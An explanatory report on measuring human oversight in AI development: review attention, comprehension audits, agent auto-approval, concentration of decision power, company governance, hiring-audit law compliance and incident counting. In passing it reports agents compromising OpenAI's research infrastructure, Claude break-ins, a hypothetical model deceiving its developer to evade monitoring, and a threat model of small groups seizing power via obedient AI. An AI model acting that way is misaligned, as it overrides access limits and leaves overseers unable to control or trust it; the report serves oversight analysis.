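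Comments are a weak proxy for attention. A reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, and automated reviewers may now deal with the minor points that people used to raise. The line counts include software-generated files, which few people would read anyway. AI use is hard to detect. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of it in 17% of changes by the end of the study, which they regard as a minimum, so the "no AI use detected" group probably contains plenty of AI-written code. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive of reduced attention".

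Companies could also record how researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues propose. GitHub does not have these records, and logging time automatically raises privacy problems. The hours spent on oversight would be most useful alongside the amount of work to review. In the GitHub study, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code per quarter in 2026 as in early 2024. If review hours had stayed the same, the time available to review each line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Companies could also use time records to check whether researchers spend the hours that AI saves them on oversight or on building more capable systems.

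### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, thesis-style interviews that would test understanding directly. Auditors could choose work at random, in response to warning signs, or for its importance or novelty. They would prepare without telling the people responsible for the work, then call a meeting on too little notice for anyone to learn the material. If the meeting didn't take place in time, the work would go on hold.

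The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. At least one person would have to show thorough understanding of each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. The standard for results and their analysis would be somewhat lower, and nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field can't yet do so. The team must also have had this understanding when it approved the work.

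Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented team whose software runs AI experiments and automatically promotes the best result. People had reviewed every change to the software, and the team explained its design well. When an auditor asked what happened to a run that stopped early, the team lead said the software excluded it. But the software filled in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team failed. In a second invented case, an engineer couldn't explain a strange test result but passed because they knew it was unresolved and could describe what the team had done about it.

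A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes specific gaps, or fail, and a single critical gap means it fails. One failure pauses only the releases that depend on the work, but a unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and individuals face no disciplinary action, so they have less reason to bluff.

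Nobody has yet tried auditing whether staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month pilot of 22 audits with no binding consequences, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps, it could be because staff understand their work well or because the audits are bad at finding gaps. A company could help settle which by asking a few volunteers to present work they had no part in and checking whether the auditors notice.

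One of the pilot's success criteria is also weaker than it looks. It requires two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each area. If 95% of ratings are passes, two auditors who assigned grades at random in that proportion would meet the target on average. Kappa would be a better test because it corrects for agreement by chance.

Auditors could also face the same pressures as other reviewers. An auditor who relies on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Audits also test knowledge more than willingness to object, so a team that understands its work perfectly could still approve something dangerous to meet a launch date. The prospect of an audit may reduce that risk a little. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

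### Approving automatically and interrupting more

Reviewers can also supervise an AI agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

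Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with users moving from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong as they gain experience. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which requires some attention. On this interpretation, the ability to intervene at the right moment matters most.

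The interruption rate could rise even if experienced users were paying less attention than before. A user who gets a permission prompt can stop the agent by refusing, which doesn't count as an interruption, but once that user turns the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Turns without prompts may also cover more work, which leaves more time for something to go wrong in each one. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare people who kept using the product with everyone who tried it, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

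Whether interrupting is an adequate substitute probably depends on whether the user can undo the action. A user who notices after ten minutes that the agent edited the wrong file has lost little, but a database deleted without a backup is gone however quickly the user notices. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents to be irreversible, so the newer style may be no weaker for most work, but it is weaker for irreversible actions unless something else checks them first. The February figures don't show how many harmful actions either group stopped, so they can't settle the matter. A fair test would plant the same problems in both kinds of session and count how many the users caught before any damage occurred.

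Auto mode now makes that advance check for many users. People see a request only when auto mode blocks an action and the agent can't find another way, or after repeated blocks. They might give each request more attention if they see fewer of them. A low override rate would be more worrying under auto mode, because most requests that reached a person would be ones the automated check had already found risky. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

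## How can concentration of decision power be measured?

Governance systems rely on people checking each other, and the checks fail when a single person, team or AI system can decide alone. For example, a reviewer who understands an agent's work and objects to it achieves little if one executive can approve it anyway. Requiring three signatures for a release also adds little protection if two of the signers always follow the third.

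Concentration can also be useful. In an emergency, one engineer who can halt the agents immediately is better than a committee that has to meet first. A sensible rule might let any one of several people stop an agent but require two or three to restart it. It therefore helps to measure the power to stop agents separately from the power to let them proceed.

### Could automation put AI research in fewer hands?

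Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group seize power. Part of their argument concerns AI companies, whose leaders currently need many skilled people to build a powerful model. Those people can object, resign or alert the public. If AI systems did the research, the leaders would need fewer people. The leaders could also train the systems to obey them and keep the most capable ones to themselves. A handful of people could then develop dangerous capabilities without anyone in a position to refuse.

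Staff numbers may not fall for a long time. Chan and colleagues note that human labour should become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. A company might hire more researchers as long as some essential task, such as setting the direction of research, still needs people. But this may only postpone the problem, and the change could be abrupt once AI can do that task.

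Automation could also make research easier to oversee, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which few employees would tolerate. But this limits the company's leaders only if somebody outside their control reads the logs. A company could also train its AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious employee might, but whoever controls the training could remove the refusals.

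The disagreement is therefore mostly about who would control the new safeguards, and the number of researchers is only a rough guide to that.

### Counting who approves

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It works for approvals too:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one person's share of all approvals. If ten people each give a tenth of the approvals, H is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one person gives 55% and nine others give 5% each, H is 0.325. Dividing 1 by H gives the equivalent number of equal approvers, which is 10 in the first case and about 3 in the second. A simple count of approvers would be ten in both.

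H depends on who counts as an approver. Suppose an automated check approves 900 of the invented company's 1,000 code changes, and ten people approve ten each. H is 0.81. If the company leaves out the automated check, H falls to 0.10. If the check runs as 90 copies of the same model and the company counts each copy as a separate approver, H falls to 0.01, which makes approval look highly decentralised. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so it is safer to count them as one approver. It is also safer to count ten managers as one if they all do what the same executive tells them.

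H also gives every approval equal weight. If ten people each approve ten changes in a year, H is 0.10 even if one person approved all ten changes that could have done serious damage. For those ten changes alone, H is 1. A company should calculate the index separately for high-stakes decisions, just as it should for coverage.

### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their influence over a group's decisions. Suppose the chair of a committee has three votes, three other members have one each, and a proposal needs four of the six votes to pass. The Banzhaf power index measures each member's influence by counting the groups that could pass a proposal with that member but not without them.

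| Group voting yes | Number of such groups | Votes | Members the group can't lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair and one other | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Chair and two others | 3 | 5 | Chair |
| Everyone | 1 | 6 | Chair |

The chair is essential in seven groups, and each of the others in one. That makes ten cases, so the chair has 70% of the power with 50% of the votes. Raising the threshold to five votes would cut the chair's power to 40% without changing anyone's votes. The chair could still block every proposal, so the index should be reported with a list of who can pass or block a decision alone.

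Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, is a more complicated case. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If they vote together and a simple majority decides, they have 100% of the power on those matters. But an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the company's directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the Trust can stop some company decisions. Neither the founders' share of the votes nor the Trust's majority of board seats would be enough on its own to describe who controls the company.

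A vacant board seat can change who holds decision power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the listing. The Trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty, and the chief executive could break ties. With seven directors and equal votes, each would have 14% of the power. With six directors and a tie-breaking vote, the chief executive has a third and the others have 13% each. If the Trust's appointees all voted one way and the remaining directors the other, the Trust's side would win 4–3 on a full board. With the seat empty, the vote would be tied 3–3 and the chief executive would decide.

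These calculations treat every combination of votes as equally likely, but real directors have allies and persuade each other. The Trust's appointees also needn't vote together or do what the Trust wants. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't work out how secure the Trust's powers are. For example, loops presumes that the agreement gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust.

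### Formal and real authority

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss who knows enough about a proposal uses their own judgement, but otherwise usually accepts the recommendation of a better-informed subordinate, provided their interests are similar enough. If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate effectively decides in a share (1 − E) × e of cases.

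The subordinate could be an AI system. Suppose the invented company's committee has time to form its own view on 30% of proposals, and the AI system has a well-informed recommendation on 90%. The AI system then effectively decides 63% of them (0.7 × 0.9). If the number of proposals triples but the committee's time doesn't, the committee can form its own view on only 10%. The AI system's share then rises to 81%, even though the company's rules haven't changed and the committee still approves every proposal.

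Formal authority can also fail because other people refuse to accept a decision. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

This episode supports one step in Davidson and colleagues' argument, because it shows how much power a company's staff can have while the company needs them. It also complicates the argument, because the staff used that power to restore a chief executive rather than restrain one. If staff lost that power, a check on leaders would disappear, but so would an obstacle to boards that try to discipline them.

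### Records of refusals and exceptions

Real authority is hard to observe directly, but decisions leave records. Suppose the invented company made 60 major decisions last year, such as starting a large training run, releasing a product or giving agents new permissions.

| Record | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Major decisions with a sign-off from someone outside the proposing team | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Proposals that the committee changed | 7 of 60 (12%) |
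| Proposals that the committee refused | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| Requests for exceptions to the policy that managers granted | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Uses of the safety chief's veto | 0 |

The 80% depends on how the company defines "outside". If 30 of the 48 people who signed report to the same executive as the proposing team, only 18 decisions, or 30%, had a sign-off independent of that executive. A stricter definition would also require that the signatory's bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and that the proposing team can't find someone else to sign if the signatory refuses.

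The number of changes and refusals has the same weakness as the override rate, because a committee that sees only good proposals should refuse very few. It can also miss influence that occurs before the committee's review, such as when staff drop their worst ideas after an informal talk with the safety chief. The company could keep the first draft of each major proposal and compare it with the version that went ahead. Substantial changes made at the reviewers' request would be evidence of real authority, even if the committee approved every final version.

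The number of exceptions granted matters less than how much activity each one covers. Suppose 26 of the 27 exceptions lasted a day, but the other permanently allowed the busiest team's agents to change live code without human approval. That one exception could cover more changes than the other 26 combined. In a real case, a single setting on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms exempted about 50,000 people from the biological classifiers. The record of each exception should therefore include its scope, expiry date, approver, and the share of activity it exempts from the rule.

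### Why an unused veto is ambiguous

The zero in the last row of the table has at least three possible explanations. There may have been nothing to veto. Staff may have expected a veto and improved their proposals in advance, in which case the power worked without anyone using it. Or the safety chief may have lacked the information or the nerve to object.

The more proposals a safety chief has reviewed without a veto, the more reason there is for suspicion. Suppose one proposal in 20 deserves a veto, and an alert chief would block every such proposal. The chief would still have a 60% chance of blocking none of the first ten (0.95^10), so ten approvals in a row are little reason for suspicion. The chance of blocking none of 60 is about 5%, so 60 approvals in a row would be a much stronger reason. But even those might have an innocent explanation if staff drop bad proposals before submitting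 them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a milder, unused power to approve some of Anthropic's Risk Reports. These reports are part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approve each report and make the final decision on the resulting development or deployment plans. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after that approval. Their approval is also required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

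On 29 April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not used that power when the August report came out less than four months later, according to thezvi and The Next Web.

There may be good explanations. The trustees might have been satisfied with what they learned in private briefings, or might have planned to start with a later report. As Anthropic (2026) points out, they hold no equity in the company, so they have no shares that could lose value after a critical review.

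Still, not requesting a review is harder to excuse than not using a veto, because asking for a review is a much smaller step than blocking a release. The Trust also had specific reasons to ask. The August report corrected a risk rating from February, and The Next Web notes that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misalignment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, had found that this section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers working at the Trust's request would have received an almost unredacted report, while METR's reviewers of the August section on misalignment had only the public one. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least request a review next time.

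One missed opportunity doesn't show that the Trust is passive. It would be easier to tell if the trustees recorded, for each report, what they received, how long they had to study it, what they asked for and why they did or didn't request a review. The power to request a review is also not fully secure, because the board can approve changes to the policy after only consulting the Trust, although the Trust's right to appoint most of the board gives it some protection.

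### Decisions, staff, spending and permissions

Four of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose bear on whether control is moving from people to AI systems, or to fewer people.

Chan and colleagues' proposed survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring real authority. Each time a company makes a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams, the people involved would record what AI contributed. It might have analysed data, drafted the memo, proposed the options, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off forms. The answers would be subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

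Researcher headcount, broken down by team and seniority, would show whether fewer people can object or check the work. Chan and colleagues would also track how much researchers' performance varies, using rough proxies such as salaries and computing budgets. A widening gap could mean a few people are getting far more out of AI tools than others. But headcount also changes with funding and the job market, and a company with 1,000 researchers can still leave every important decision to one person.

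The capital share is

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ all research spending × 100%.

Suppose the invented company spends $80 million on computing and $20 million on staff and other costs, so computing's share of its spending is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget for one huge training run, the share rises to 89%, although the same people make the same decisions. A rising share can be a sign of automation, but it doesn't show who holds power. Chan and colleagues link it to the extent of automation, not to oversight.

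Permission lists record what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. A list might let agents modify production code after a review but forbid them to start training runs. These lists are fairly easy to compile, since a company must already decide what its agents can access. But they describe formal authority, and Chan and colleagues caution that practice may differ. They are therefore most useful alongside the exception record and the decision survey. If the list requires human approval for training runs, but the survey shows that people adopted the AI's recommendation unchanged for 19 of the last 20, the AI may have more authority than the list suggests.

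### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes some of the most detailed public figures on AI's share of research work. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each human day.

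However, the figure measures running time, not output, so eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure includes the hours of all agents, even those that run in parallel or are started by other agents. The total comes to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day.

The average also doesn't show who directs the agents. Ten researchers who each run 3.1 agents all day give the same average as one researcher who runs 31 while nine colleagues run none. The Herfindahl index for agent time would be 0.10 in the first case and 1 in the second. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that use is quite uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.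 In a group of 100, the ten heaviest users would use at least $70,000 a day and the lighter half about $30,000 at most. This is some evidence that the capacity to do research is concentrated, though heavy users don't necessarily make the important decisions.

OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce. This fits the claim but supports it only weakly, because an agent might write 50,000 lines of code and one sentence recommending which model to train next, and the sentence could matter more. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents evidently still needed help with such tasks, but correcting an agent's code doesn't necessarily involve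 deciding what the code is for.

OpenAI provided better evidence of human control when it stopped some of its work. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed.

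People at OpenAI were able to stop an important project. But other models took up about 85% of the computing power that the Astra-class models lost, so total computing use barely fell. This was a sensible way to use idle machines if the danger was specific to Astra, but if the danger came from the pace of research as a whole, the restriction did little to reduce it. A useful record of such decisions would include what the company stopped, what replaced it, who decided and who could have reversed the decision.

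## Can outsiders tell whether rules and company commitments are being followed?

Directors can ask to see the records behind an indicator, but job applicants, journalists and researchers usually can't. Even a regulator may know only what companies publish and what people complain about. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, shows how little these sources can reveal. It has been in force since July 2023.

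Local Law 144 requires a covered employer to have an independent auditor test the software every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply.

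### 391 employers and 18 audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, including 11 employers with both.

The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including people's. If two employers use the same software, only one of them might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have done an audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues call this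 "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the absence of a published audit is lawful.

They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the search had missed, so an audit that seems to be missing may also just be hard to find.

The compliance rate would be

compliance rate = covered employers that published an audit ÷ all covered employers.

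Eighteen audits would be a compliance rate of 90% if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but only 6% if it covered 300. It's also uncertain whether all 18 should count, because one employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so anyone who didn't save the earlier version cannot compare the two.

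### Why the published results looked good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold, though the published ratios might be typical of hiring software. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the researchers began their search, but nobody outside the company knows why.

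Employers have a reason to hold back bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published low ratio would help the plaintiff. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 50 with good results publish them, and only one of the other 50 does, about 95% of the published audits will look good.

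Missing data can also make audit results look better than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women in an audit advance, for a ratio of 0.9. The auditor left out another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the true ratio would be 0.64. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing applicants could often be enough to bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

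### One violation or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces New York City's AI hiring law, reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller published the review in December 2025, covering the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025.

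If all 17 were real violations, the city had found at most about 6% of them. Nobody has established that they were, and the city declined to investigate them all in full. Some companies may also account for more than one, so the figures don't show that 17 of the 32 broke the law. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. (Their firm sells these audits.)

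The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither count includes employers that should have published one and didn't. Failing to publish a required audit is probably the most important kind of violation.

The agency had formal procedures for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it made little use of either. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and had not received a significant number of complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) puts the number of complaints during the audit period at two.

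The agency could have received two complaints in two years whether or not employers were obeying the law. Applicants can't complain about software they don't know about, and non-compliant employers may not give them the notice that would tell them. Some complaints may also have been lost. When state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. To illustrate, using invented figures for everything except that failure rate, suppose employers unlawfully screened 8,000 applicants. If one in 50 realised it, one in 20 of those complained, and a quarter of the complaints arrived, the agency would receive two.

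The agency maintained in its reply to the auditors that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of bias audits. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the two steps that would have best shown whether the low numbers reflected compliance.

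Enforcement may be getting stricter. In May 2026 a City Council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the agency to handle complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more staff, a bigger budget and a research and analysis division, and tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but if WilmerHale is right, recorded violations will probably rise over the next few years even if employers' behaviour improves.

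### Scorecards for AI developers

Outsiders have also graded AI developers directly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as where its training data came from and how much computing power it used.

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 items, which accounts for most of the increase. For the third, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed many of the items and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

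The drop from 58 to 40 therefore doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became. Suppose ten companies kept the same scores, averaging 58, and three newcomers averaged 20. The overall average would fall to 49 without any company disclosing less than before. Measuring a change in behaviour requires scoring the same companies on the same items in both years.

The index measures what companies disclose, not how they behave. A developer can earn a point for reporting its energy use, however high, and lose one for not disclosing an excellent safeguard. Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can't check a claim that a company never makes, but a high score is not evidence that a company's models are safe.

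The AI Safety Index tries to grade conduct as well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collects evidence on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, and a panel of experts uses it to assign letter grades.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
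| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The grades went up, but the institute also changed its indicators between editions, which may explain some of the rise. Some of the evidence concerns conduct, such as how models perform on safety tests, but much of the rest comes from published policies and companies' answers to a questionnaire. For example, the experts can see that a company has a whistleblowing policy, but they are much less able to find out what happened to employees who used it.

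### What incident counts measure

Counting incidents might seem to avoid this reliance on what companies say about themselves. Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection. In a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that misuse incidents have grown "precipitously", particularly those involving cyber attacks and sexual abuse material.

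Such counts can also rise because people record a larger share of incidents, just as the invented company's search team would find more harmful changes if it examined more changes. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard. This is a good way to find more incidents, but it makes the yearly totals harder to compare.

The amount of AI use also matters when interpreting incident counts. Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year, or more than fivefold. If incidents had doubled over the same period, the number per dollar of revenue would have fallen by at least 60%. Revenue is a rough measure of use, and people would still have suffered twice as many incidents, so both the total and the rate are worth knowing.

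Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. The table applies the definitions collected in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) to three invented cases.

| Case | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent starts to wipe a hospital's records and a nurse stops it in time | Yes, as near harm | No | No |
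| A patient nearly dies after following a chatbot's advice on doses | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring in ordinary use, and nobody is hurt | Only if harm was close | No | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

There is also no settled way to count one failure that happens many times. Anthropic's missing biological filters, described earlier, could be counted as one incident or as 133 million unprotected exchanges.

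The California and EU laws described earlier now require some reporting, and New York State's RAISE Act, which adopts California's definition, takes effect in January 2027. These laws have not yet given the public a reliable trend, because the reports go to officials and California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

That summary could be short because three of California's four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July would probably not count unless they met that last condition. The developer initially decides whether an event qualifies, much as New York employers decide whether their software does. A total of zero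 could therefore mean that nothing happened or that companies had decided nothing was reportable.

There are ways to get more out of imperfect counts. Deaths are harder to overlook than minor faults, so if reports of minor faults triple while deaths stay level, better reporting is a likely explanation. Comparing two lists can also give an idea of how many incidents both have missed. If one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both, the second contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 150 ÷ 0.3, or 500, in total. In general,

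estimated total = incidents in list A × incidents in list B ÷ incidents in both.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. Two databases that both rely on news coverage will include many of the same well-publicised cases and miss many of the same obscure ones, so the real total is probably higher than the estimate.

News coverage and automatic alarms both miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also point out that older high-risk industries have widely used systems for recording near misses, while AI does not. Without such a system, outsiders mostly learn about a weakness after it has hurt somebody.

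### A survey of 16 employees

Outsiders can sometimes check more if a company shows them unpublished material. METR used such material to review one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of the model's ability to work autonomously had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

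The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought it could. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May and gave several reasons why the survey was weak evidence.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million. A claim that a risk is very low depends on that difference, and METR rated this a significant problem.

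METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at estimating their effects.

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Employees were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. If the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff and none of them held a view, up to about 17% of the staff could still have held it.

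Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Even if everyone was honest, the procedure could bias the result, because nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider. Some of them may have misread the question too, but corrections could move the result in only one direction.

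One of the five never answered directly, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the threshold had not been met. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and that one didn't answer directly.

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements in March and two finished versions of the review in April. The second version assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the account of the survey more accurate, but they couldn't make the survey more informative. For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

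METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report it was reviewing. It had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A similar review done before a new model's release would have no evidence from public use.

### Checking a reported number

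Suppose the invented company announces that its reviewers dealt with 98% of 5,000 serious flags within 24 hours. To check this, an outsider needs to know how the company defined "serious" and whether it changed that definition during the year. The outsider also needs the monitor's original log and has to choose which flags to examine. If the 98% is right, a random sample of 100 flags should contain about two late ones, and the chance of finding six or more is less than 2%.

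If the company picks the 100 flags, the check shows very little. Random selection won't help either if someone has already relabelled 500 late flags as minor, because the sample can't include them. The outsider also needs a sample of the flags labelled minor and, as with the inventory described earlier, records from outside the monitoring team. In New York, no one had an equivalent list of the employers that should have published audits.

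Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even with access to records, two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool. Publishing the method along with each result lets other people see why the results differ.

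An outsider may also need to test the system directly. The state auditors learned more about New York's complaint process by phoning the helpline than they could have by counting the complaints on file. At the invented company, the outsider could plant a serious flag and time the response.

Finally, readers need to know whether the company could have blocked an unfavourable result. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, which might have been a serious weakness, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was left out at a company's request. Readers still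 have to trust METR on that, but they don't have to rely only on the companies' word.

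## Why does an indicator lose its meaning when it becomes a target?

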